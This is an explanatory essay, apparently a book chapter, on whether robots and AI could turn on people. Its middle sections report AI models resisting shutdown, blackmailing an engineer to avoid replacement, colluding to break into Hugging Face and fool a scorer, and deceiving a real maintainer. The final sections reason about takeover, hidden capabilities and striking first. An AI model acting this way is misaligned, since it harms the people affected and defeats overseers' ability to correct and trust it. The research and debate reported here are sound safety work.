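Most of the arguments for giving robots a human shape concern work. That shape could also help in a fight, because a robot with legs could climb stairs and one with good hands could use the rifles and lorries that people already have. But a machine doesn't need fingers to fire a built-in weapon, or legs to get upstairs if it can fly.

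The war in Ukraine supports this. By 2025 both armies relied on small flying drones. Many were cheap and carried an explosive straight into a vehicle or trench. Pilots steer most of them by video link. Because jamming can cut a radio link, some drones trail a fibre-optic cable several kilometres long.

On the ground, the armies use low wheeled and tracked robots, mainly to take ammunition and food to the front and bring back the wounded, though some lay mines or carry machine guns. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots in the assault. Humanoids played no significant part in any of this.

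Attack drones avoid several of the problems that limit other robots. A drone can enter through a window, so it doesn't have to turn a doorknob. It needs to work only once, so a battery that lasts less than an hour is enough. It also doesn't have to be very reliable. A factory can't use a robot that fails at half its tasks, but an army may be satisfied if it launches a hundred cheap drones and hits fifty targets.

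The drones still need people to charge the batteries, attach the explosives and replace bent propellers, and usually to pick the target and fly the machine. Software can already guide some drones through the last part of an attack after the link fails, so the pilot may become less necessary, but preparing the drones still takes hands. Robots' lack of dexterity is therefore a weak reason to think that machines couldn't hurt people, but a much better reason to think that they couldn't keep an attack going by themselves.

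### What humanoids can do in late 2026

Videos show humanoids dancing in formation, boxing and doing backflips. These are real physical achievements, but a company can rehearse a routine, film it until it works and publish the best attempt. Epoch AI, a research group, uses more informative criteria: how often a robot succeeds, how fast it is compared with a person, what it costs and whether it can handle new objects and places. It excludes robots that follow a script or have a person at the controls.

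By those standards, the best results come from simple factory jobs. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo humanoids that load parts at ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. After a year they had worked for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. Each cycle takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. At first their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps.

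A 98% success rate is good for one movement but much less good for a long job. If a task has 20 steps and the robot has a 98% chance of getting each one right, it will finish without a mistake about 67% of the time. With 50 steps, that falls to 36%. Human workers can correct a slip without thinking, and how well robots handle long jobs depends heavily on how well they learn to recover from their own mistakes.

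At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in just over 1,250 hours, according to Centrum.cz. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The robot repeated one operation for eleven months in an area BMW had prepared for it, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with problems.

In March 2026 Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car company, reported that a humanoid fitting fasteners in its car factory had succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours, and in July it put the rate at 98%. In November it released a film of two humanoids sorting car panels through an eight-hour shift. Playtech's *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto* notes that the film runs at up to a hundred times normal speed, and that Xiaomi did not publish the number of parts sorted, the error rate or how often people stepped in.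 When one of the robots dropped a part, a wheeled robot came to deal with it.

Unfamiliar places are much harder. In September, Figure tested its robots on household chores in 30 homes they had not seen before, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots succeeded 56% of the time, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson had already pointed out that a robot can fold towels with a simple pinch and no sense of touch, so the result is little evidence of whether a robot could light a match.

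Robots are beginning to do fine work, mostly those that sense force. At the Shanghai industrial fair in September, Flexiv Robotics showed robot arms that plug memory cards into running servers, adjusting by sight and touch. A factory in the city already uses the system. This rather supports Brooks, who claimed that robots couldn't do without touch but never that they couldn't use it.

Companies are ordering more humanoid robots, but the orders are conditional. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the warehouse operator GXO may take up to 1,000 over four years if trials succeed.

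### How fast the bodies might improve

In October 2025, roboticists at the IROS conference in Hangzhou debated whether humanoids would soon replace most human workers (by 2050, according to Nautilus). About 80% of the audience of 3,000 said no, and the no side gained more votes during the debate.

The vote is evidence from people who know how often robots fail, but Sandberg would say that this knowledge might also mislead them. When asked whether the audience shared a blind spot, Goldberg said the technology wasn't there yet. The question voted on was also about jobs, and one panellist argued that a humanoid would cost more than a worker's wages. Someone could vote no for that reason and still expect very capable robots. Goldberg suggested that a humanoid might manage as a night watchman, since the job could be just walking around.

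Others in the industry expect faster progress. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that robots run on, said in March 2025 that the problem was "a few years" away. Scientific American contrasts him with Brooks, who thought the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off. According to All About Industries, experts at ICRA, another large conference, held in Vienna in June 2026, still thought humanoids needed extensive training before they could work in factories, but expected them to become part of working life in the medium term.

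Holson's experience should make the sceptics cautious. In September 2025 he published a set of challenges for humanoids, including opening a door with a round knob, hanging up a man's shirt and using a key. Brooks cited them as examples of what robots couldn't do. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat his test within months. A robot that passes once may still fail often when it repeats the task all day. But the robots in Munroe's scenario lost because they couldn't get past the laboratory door, and opening a door with a round knob was one of Holson's easy challenges.

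## What AI systems do when their task conflicts with their operators

A robot that can open doors and use keys endangers the people who run it only if the software controlling it sometimes works against them. This should happen if the argument from instrumental goals is right, but probably not if machines want nothing, as Boden claims. Researchers can now check, because language models work for hours at a time with software tools and leave records of what they do. Many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning is useful evidence, though a model may act for reasons that don't appear in it.

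An AI system that disobeys may be pursuing its task past the limits people set, trying to preserve itself, acting out of hostility to people, or misunderstanding what they asked. The disobedience alone doesn't show which, so the details of each test matter.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems, which they fetched one at a time by running a small program. Partway through, a message told the models that requesting the next problem would shut them down, so a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the series. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

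Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He does not find this very surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think the shutdown served any purpose.

Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when they used the strictest wording, quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction." Palisade concluded that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often don't eliminate it.

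### The case for ambiguous instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The same person had told the models both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. The researchers rebuilt Palisade's test and ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

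| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown before the task is finished, with no advance instruction about it | 7% |
| The same, with an advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown outranks the task | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

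The 7% overstates the problem because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to hand in answers early as well as tampering with the shutdown. They also ran the last three versions 500 times each on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and neither tried to avoid shutdown.

The version that ends with the shutdown is the most informative. A system that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the last maths problem as before it, but all three models accepted shutdown once they had finished. LeCun made the same point about Russell's coffee robot.

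A thousand runs without a failure still leave room for rare ones. If the true rate of resistance were 3 in 1,000, an experiment of this size would find nothing about 5% of the time:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about 90% of such experiments would find nothing, but a company that ran the model a million times a day would see about a hundred cases each day. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own in their version of the test, which shows that changing a few words can make a large difference.

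One reader objected that the model may have recognized the advantage of staying on but obeyed a clear order because it gave the order more weight. A co-author replied that the results can be explained by the model protecting a particular task from interruption, without a general tendency to seek survival. The reader answered that a model could develop that general tendency from protecting a task just by thinking further ahead.

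The two explanations are more compatible than they seem. The unfinished task gives the model a reason to resist, and the unclear instruction lets it do so. Palisade's researchers also attribute most of the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task. Resisting in order to finish a task is an instrumental goal of the kind Omohundro described, but a weak one, since a sentence in the instructions can usually override it.

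Thorstad adds that no model in Palisade's test could have caused serious harm by staying on, and that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions. He warns against drawing large conclusions from one study of one task. His caution is fair for this experiment, but people will also give unclear instructions to systems that control more important things than a maths test.

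### A robot dog with a shutdown button

Palisade Research later repeated the idea with a robot. In its *Technical Report*, a language model controls a robot dog, sees through its camera and has orders to patrol a room. The room contains a large red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". When a person presses it, the robot will shut down at its next action.

After seeing someone press the button, the model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the physical result neither confirms nor contradicts the simulated one. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but did not end it.

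Unlike the maths test, the dog's patrol had no end, so a shutdown at any time would interrupt it. Many jobs that companies have in mind for robots, such as guarding a site or keeping shelves full, also have no end.

The test shows that a language model can still resist shutdown when it controls a robot body, but not that it will use the body to resist. In Palisade's example, the model changed the robot dog's software, which a model without a body could also have done. An uprising would require something closer to physical resistance, such as a robot standing between a person and the shutdown button.

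### Blackmail in an invented company

Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a newer system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, also called "Agentic Misalignment", of 16 models from several companies. Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario 100 times for each model. In *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) reports rates from 79% to 96% for leading models. Other scenarios tested whether models would leak company secrets or take actions that could lead to someone's death.

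The obvious objection is that the set-up was artificial. The researchers gave the model a threat, a deadline and a guilty secret it could use, and left it few other ways to prevent the replacement. Anthropic itself called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. But if this combination of threat and secret came up in just one of every million jobs, a model with a 96% blackmail rate that did a hundred million jobs a day would still blackmail 96 people a day.

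Anthropic argued that the models acted from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion or error. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses that passage as survey material in a study of how people respond to descriptions that make AI sound human. The phrase describes what the models wrote before they acted, but a model that learned from millions of stories can reason carefully while playing a cornered villain. The planning alone therefore doesn't prove that the model was trying to save itself.

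Anthropic now partly accepts this explanation. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. If that is correct, stories about robot uprisings helped produce the behaviour that people now cite as a warning of one. This explanation would be reassuring only if developers could remove the cause, because an email threatening to expose someone does the same damage whether or not the AI that wrote it is playing a part.

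Newer Claude models seem to have stopped resorting to blackmail in this test. According to heise, Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received full marks. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* is more cautious. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented temptations similar to those in the test, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from that training.

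Training on similar scenarios may therefore teach a model to pass the test without changing how it acts elsewhere. Anthropic got the same improvement by training on examples in which the AI gives advice on a difficult problem instead of facing the temptation itself. This took only 3 million tokens of text, about 1/28 of what the other method used, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. These results are good evidence that developers can change these tendencies, and they count against the view that a drive to survive is inevitable.

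Researchers keep finding new problems, though. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's research blog describes failures that are less dramatic than blackmail but easier to imagine in an ordinary office. Models in simulated workplaces altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into practice software through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these later joined the attack.

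METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. Over six days they examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not solve by the permitted route. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are like this, which they had not intended. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found messages from other agents and began to work together. Within hours they worked out how to produce any flag without breaking into anything. They held back from using this method because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for taking a short cut.

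As METR understands it, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive a nonexistent reader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, 89 hoped to find solutions or other agents' records, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Agents could give more than one reason. When METR sorted them by main motive, about 60% wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or records. OpenAI had earlier said that its agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's account puts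 more emphasis on understanding the scorer.

The instructions allowed only one route to the flag, and agents often noted in their reasoning that they were going beyond it, so misunderstood instructions can't explain the attack. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only "target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

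A wish to survive explains this behavior even less well. Agents asked others to run experiments that would probably end their own runs, and some agreed. One that still had a large budget wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and concluded that sacrificing itself was rational. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing and had little to lose, so their choice wasn't purely altruistic. But an agent that valued its continued existence would have had a strong reason to refuse, even with a failing score.

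The transcripts also contain very little that resembles hostility. One agent gained the ability to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but chose not to because of the ethical risk, though it kept exploring the system. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, some noted this and waited for it to return. The agents mostly tried to deceive the scorer and automated security checks, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

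Indifference was the bigger problem. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did. One thought about reporting some exposed passwords but decided that wasn't its task.

The incident is the best evidence so far that machines can act together without a person organising them. Wilson's doubts about machines banding together carry little weight here, because nearly all of these agents were copies of two OpenAI models, and about 95% were copies of one experimental model. They divided up the work and appointed coordinators, although they also overwrote one another's files and argued about it. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they cooperated so easily.

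METR's account of the agents' motives may be unreliable because it depends on analysis by a model that took part in the attack. The investigators could not read so many transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

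### Nineteen actions in the British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. It had set agents based on seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, over 122 runs. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop models from helping with cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system, and the institute stopped all the runs within about an hour.

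AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

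Even the 21% figure needs careful interpretation, because the runs weren't fully independent. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The institute called this its clearest example of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person by an agent that had no specific instruction to deceive, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

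The test was partly to blame. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, and no one had told it to leave real people alone. But AISI says this doesn't explain everything, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, and the evidence so far is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it made a factual mistake rather than knowingly deceiving a real person.

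The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls all this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The comparison suits the British case well, since a genie grants a wish by means the wisher would never have allowed. It is also Wiener's old worry about purpose, except that these agents often had enough information to see that nobody would approve.

### How the developers rate the risk

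Developers' published ratings of the risk from their own models are much lower than these incidents might suggest. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's misaligned actions very low but not negligible.

That rating could be right even if the model sometimes disobeys, because the risk of harm depends on what a model can do and how closely people watch it, as well as on what it aims for. The evidence from July partly supports this view. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests, and Hugging Face locked the agents out.

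AISI says, however, that its worst cases failed partly because an alert human noticed them, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. It also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. A company's rating of one model in February can likewise be out of date by July. Developers also have an interest in low ratings, which is a good reason for outsiders to check them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

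### Which explanation fits

The record best fits the explanation that AI systems pursue a task past its limits, although "task" is slightly inaccurate. The agents at OpenAI mostly stopped trying to do their impossible tasks and sought a passing score instead, as Christiano's account of training would predict. The British agents seem to have been trying to solve the challenge itself.

Confusion explains many of the results in the shutdown tests and probably some of those in the British runs. Little of the behavior outside the blackmail scenario can be explained by a desire to survive, and even there the model may have been acting out a familiar plot. Nobody has produced good evidence of hostility, but few of these tests were designed to find it, because in nearly all of them the system had something to gain by misbehaving.

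Different findings would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of a task or score | The system stops misbehaving once it has succeeded, or once it learns that nobody will score the run |
| Wish to survive | It resists shutdown after finishing its work, despite a clear order, even when resisting costs it points |
| Hostility to people | It harms people when this does nothing for its task, its score or its survival |
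| Confusion | It stops as soon as someone explains the limit or tells it that the people are real |

The test for survival is the closest to complete, because Google DeepMind's researchers have already moved the shutdown to the end of the task. They would still need to add the threat of replacement, deduct points when the model resists, and repeat the test on the kind of persistent agent that attacked Hugging Face.

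Such an experiment has to convince the model that the situation is real. In Google DeepMind's test, Gemini sometimes considered whether the shutdown message was itself the real puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs in which it didn't comply at once. When it had been instructed in advance to comply, it failed less often, but it considered this possibility in 89% of those failures. A model that suspects a puzzle may resist because it thinks the examiners want it to, or behave well because it knows they are watching. METR therefore wants companies to also investigate serious incidents outside the planned tests, and to trace the motives behind them back to training. If OpenAI retrained its experimental model without impossible tasks and the model then left other companies' computers alone, that would be better evidence of the cause than more explanations from the agents themselves.

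## Whether machines would gain by fighting people over resources

The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed very little hostility, but a machine doesn't need hostility to start a fight. If Bostrom is right that energy and materials help with almost any goal, a machine might fight people just to get more of both. Whether it would gain depends on what people have that it could use, what it could get by trading, and what it would lose by fighting.

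### Room for both

Machines need no food or air. Solar panels work well in deserts where hardly anyone lives, and computers could run in orbit or on the Moon. The machines would also lose their trading partners in a war.

At first, machines and people would have plenty of room. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres and receives roughly 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. If solar panels covered all of it and turned a fifth of the light into electricity, they would produce 450 terawatts, more than twenty times the power people use today from all sources.

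Growth could use up that room quickly, though. If machines started with 1 terawatt and doubled their consumption every year, by the ninth year they would need more power than the Sahara could supply, and by the eighteenth more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nobody knows whether machines could grow that fast, and a machine with a modest task would have no reason to try.

Machines would need energy, land and metals, as people do, and people already occupy the convenient places. Data centres and towns both need flat sites with water and a strong grid connection. Deserts have sunlight but few ports or transformer factories. At first, therefore, the most useful places for machines would be those where people already live and work.

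### Why a better producer still trades

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

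For machines, the scarce resource might be computing time. Suppose an hour of it is worth 1,000 points to them, and steering a robot through a server repair takes half an hour, or 500 points. A person offers to do the repair in exchange for a vaccine formula that the machines can work out in six minutes, or 100 points. The machines save 400 points by accepting, even if their robot would have done the repair faster. As they get better at their main work, each hour of computing becomes more valuable, so they gain more by having someone else do the repairs.

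The economics writer Noah Smith built an optimistic case on this principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but still thinks it possible, and perhaps even likely, that the great majority of people will have well-paid jobs. Many readers took this as a promise, so when he reposted the piece two years later, he stressed that he had only called this outcome possible.

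Smith's argument works only if machines face a limit that doesn't affect people in the same way. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* suggests that this limit could be computing power, whereas people are limited by time. Smith was writing about jobs, but his argument also applies to war. If machines profited from people's work, they would lose that profit by killing the workers.

### When the land is worth more than the worker

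Suppose a person lives on one hectare and does work worth 10 points a year to the machines. If the machines used the hectare for solar panels or a factory, it would yield 1,000 points a year.

| What the machines do | Yearly value to them |
|---|---|
| Ignore the person | 0 |
| Trade with the person | 10 |
| Take the hectare | 1,000, less the cost of taking it |

Comparative advantage shows that trading is better for the machines than ignoring the person, because 10 is more than 0, but not that trading is better than taking the land. Taking it would gain the machines 990 points a year, so even if they lost 5,000 points in the fight, they would make up the loss in a little over five years.

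Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2024 essay, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts the principle, and gives an example in which trade cuts one country's labour from 26 hours to 25 and another's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. He points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the work they could have bought from the people there was not necessarily worth more to them than the land.

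A peaceful deal over the hectare is still possible. If the owner leased it to the machines for 500 points a year, the machines would keep the other 500, far more than the 10 they got from trading. The owner could live on the rent if food and housing cost less than 500. But someone with no land, whose work is worth 10 points, could not afford a hectare that the machines would rent for hundreds. In a discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a critic likewise argues that market wages may not be enough to live on. People without property could therefore starve without any machine attacking them, and those with property would be safe only as long as the machines respected their ownership.

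### The comparison with horses

Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but that did not save their jobs, because their work was often worth less than the cost of feeding and stabling them. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) calls the comparison with horses one of the most common replies to his claim that human work would keep its value. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks comparative advantage guarantees a living, but a poorer guide to what would happen to people, because horses owned nothing and had no say in how their owners used the land. Much of the decline in horses also happened because owners bred fewer of them. People own nearly everything now, and they could vote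 for a tax on machines or blow up a power line.

Other critics of Smith accept the principle of comparative advantage but think little follows from it. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail once machines are capable enough. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle implies nothing about how high wages will be, how many jobs will remain or who will receive the gains.

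Labour market data can't yet settle this, because Smith's argument is about machines that do everything better than people, and today's machines still do many tasks worse. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) asks when AI would displace human workers as engines displaced horses. He finds the data mixed, although payrolls show fewer young people working in the occupations most exposed to AI.

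### Sparing the sunlight

Some optimists say the Solar System is so big that superintelligent machines would have no use for Earth. One way to test this claim is to consider machines that surround the Sun with solar collectors and capture nearly all its light. The Sun would be an obvious target because computers need mass and energy, and *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth.

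To keep Earth alive, the machines would have to leave a gap in the collectors. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to Earth, and Earth catches only a disc of it:

(6,371 km ÷ 149,600,000 km)² ÷ 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, so the machines would lose almost nothing by leaving the gap. Yudkowsky replies that a loss being small is not a reason to accept it. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. He would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. The stranger couldn't get the money by selling him a biscuit either, even if he valued it at $77, because he could buy one for less elsewhere.

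This refutes the argument from size alone. But Arnault might well give $77 to someone he cared about a little, and Yudkowsky says his comparison applies only to goals that a rich man doesn't share. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a reader points to his assumption that the superintelligences "don't care about you."

Paul Christiano thinks that even slight concern for people might be enough for a machine to spare them. Suppose a machine gives people's survival one billionth of the weight it gives to everything else it could do with the Sun's energy. That is about twice the share of that energy lost through the gap, so the machine would leave the gap open. Yudkowsky agrees that a machine that cared would spare people, and says the size of the Solar System would then hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about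 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in all, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing their food would take far more, but still much less than all of that sunlight. Yudkowsky doesn't believe developers know how to give a machine this concern.

The July break-in is weak evidence for both sides. One agent held back for ethical reasons, which suggests that training on human writing can leave a machine with some concern for others, but none of the agents warned a human. Concern for people can also lead to something they would hate, as it does with Williamson's humanoids. A machine that gave people one billionth of its concern might do no more than keep a few thousand of them in a reserve.

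The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion also applies only after the machines have built collectors around the Sun. Before that, nearly all their materials and energy would have to come from Earth, and leaving people their share would mean giving up a much larger fraction of the total. Early machines would also be weaker and depend more on people's labour, so the greatest danger might come when they no longer needed people but still needed the planet.

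Yudkowsky's argument also depends on some machine trying to capture all the light instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He defends this by saying that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also cites a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The target program had failed to start, so o1 found a mistake in the test set-up and restarted the program with a command that revealed the answer. Training on hard problems evidently produces persistence, but that task ended as soon as o1 had the answer. A machine would try to capture all the light only if it had a goal that more energy would always help it achieve a little better.

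Yudkowsky and Soares expanded the wider case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, they hold that if any laboratory or country builds a superintelligence, everyone dies, so measures that seem extreme are necessary. They don't propose to bargain with a superintelligence. But in a footnote that the critical review quotes, they say that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, should eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder."

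### The cost of a war

The land and sunlight examples leave out most of what the machines would lose in a war. Political scientists have a standard way to account for these losses. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening despite the losses they cause. It shows that, under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting.

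Suppose people and machines are in dispute over resources worth 100 points. The machines have a 0.8 chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 15 points by fighting.

- The machines can expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from a war.
- People can expect 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5.

The machines do better by settling than by fighting if they get more than 65, and people do better if they get more than 5, which leaves less than 95 for the machines. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives the machines between 65 and 95. This bargaining range is 30 points wide because a settlement saves the 30 points that a war would destroy.

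The same calculation is much less comforting when the machines are stronger. If their chance of winning is 0.99 and they lose only 1 point by fighting, they can expect 98 from a war, so a peaceful settlement can leave people with at most 2. People might have to accept even less, since they would lose almost everything in a war. Two per cent of the world's resources could support a lot of people, but such a settlement would still be an AI takeover.

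People can improve these terms even if they can't win a war. If they had an off switch that stopped the machines' attack one time in ten, the machines' chance of winning would drop from 0.99 to about 0.89, and people could keep up to 12 points instead of 2. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. People could manage fairly well without those chips, but the machines might not. If the threat raised the machines' losses from war from 1 point to 20, people could keep up to 21.

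A threat of this kind would itself be dangerous, because it could go off by accident and the machines would have a strong reason to disable it first.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders might go to war even if a settlement would always destroy less. Each side may have reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength, or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

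Hidden strength can cause a war. Suppose machines and people are dividing 100 units of resources, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. The machines think they have a 0.9 chance of winning, so they expect 75 from a war and won't accept less. People think the machines' chance is 0.5, so they expect 35 from a war and won't let the machines have more than 65. No division satisfies both, although if they agreed on the odds, they could find one that left both better off than fighting. Tests of what AI systems can do might prevent this kind of war, unless the systems hid their abilities during the tests.

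Machines might also be wrong. OpenAI's agents, for example, spent days trying to deceive a reader who did not exist. Fearon's model describes what well-informed, rational opponents would do, and the first machines able to start a war might not be well informed or rational.

The problem of trust becomes severe when power is shifting. Suppose the machines have a 0.2 chance of winning this year and will have a 0.9 chance in five years, with losses from fighting still at 15 a side.

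- If people fight this year, they can expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65.
- If they wait five years, the machines can expect 75 from a war, so people can keep at most 25.

The machines could promise today to leave people 70 points for ever. People would benefit from accepting this promise if they could trust it, but in five years the machines would gain by breaking it, and nobody could make them keep it. People therefore have a reason to attack while they are still stronger. The machines, if they can work this out, have a reason to hide how fast they are improving, or to strike first.

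Historians have explained some human wars by one side's fear that its rival would soon be too strong to defeat. Before the First World War, for example, German leaders feared this about Russia. But shutting down an AI system is much easier than fighting such a war. As long as people can easily shut it down, a system with plans of its own is in more danger during the early years than people are.

### Legal rights that would make peace pay

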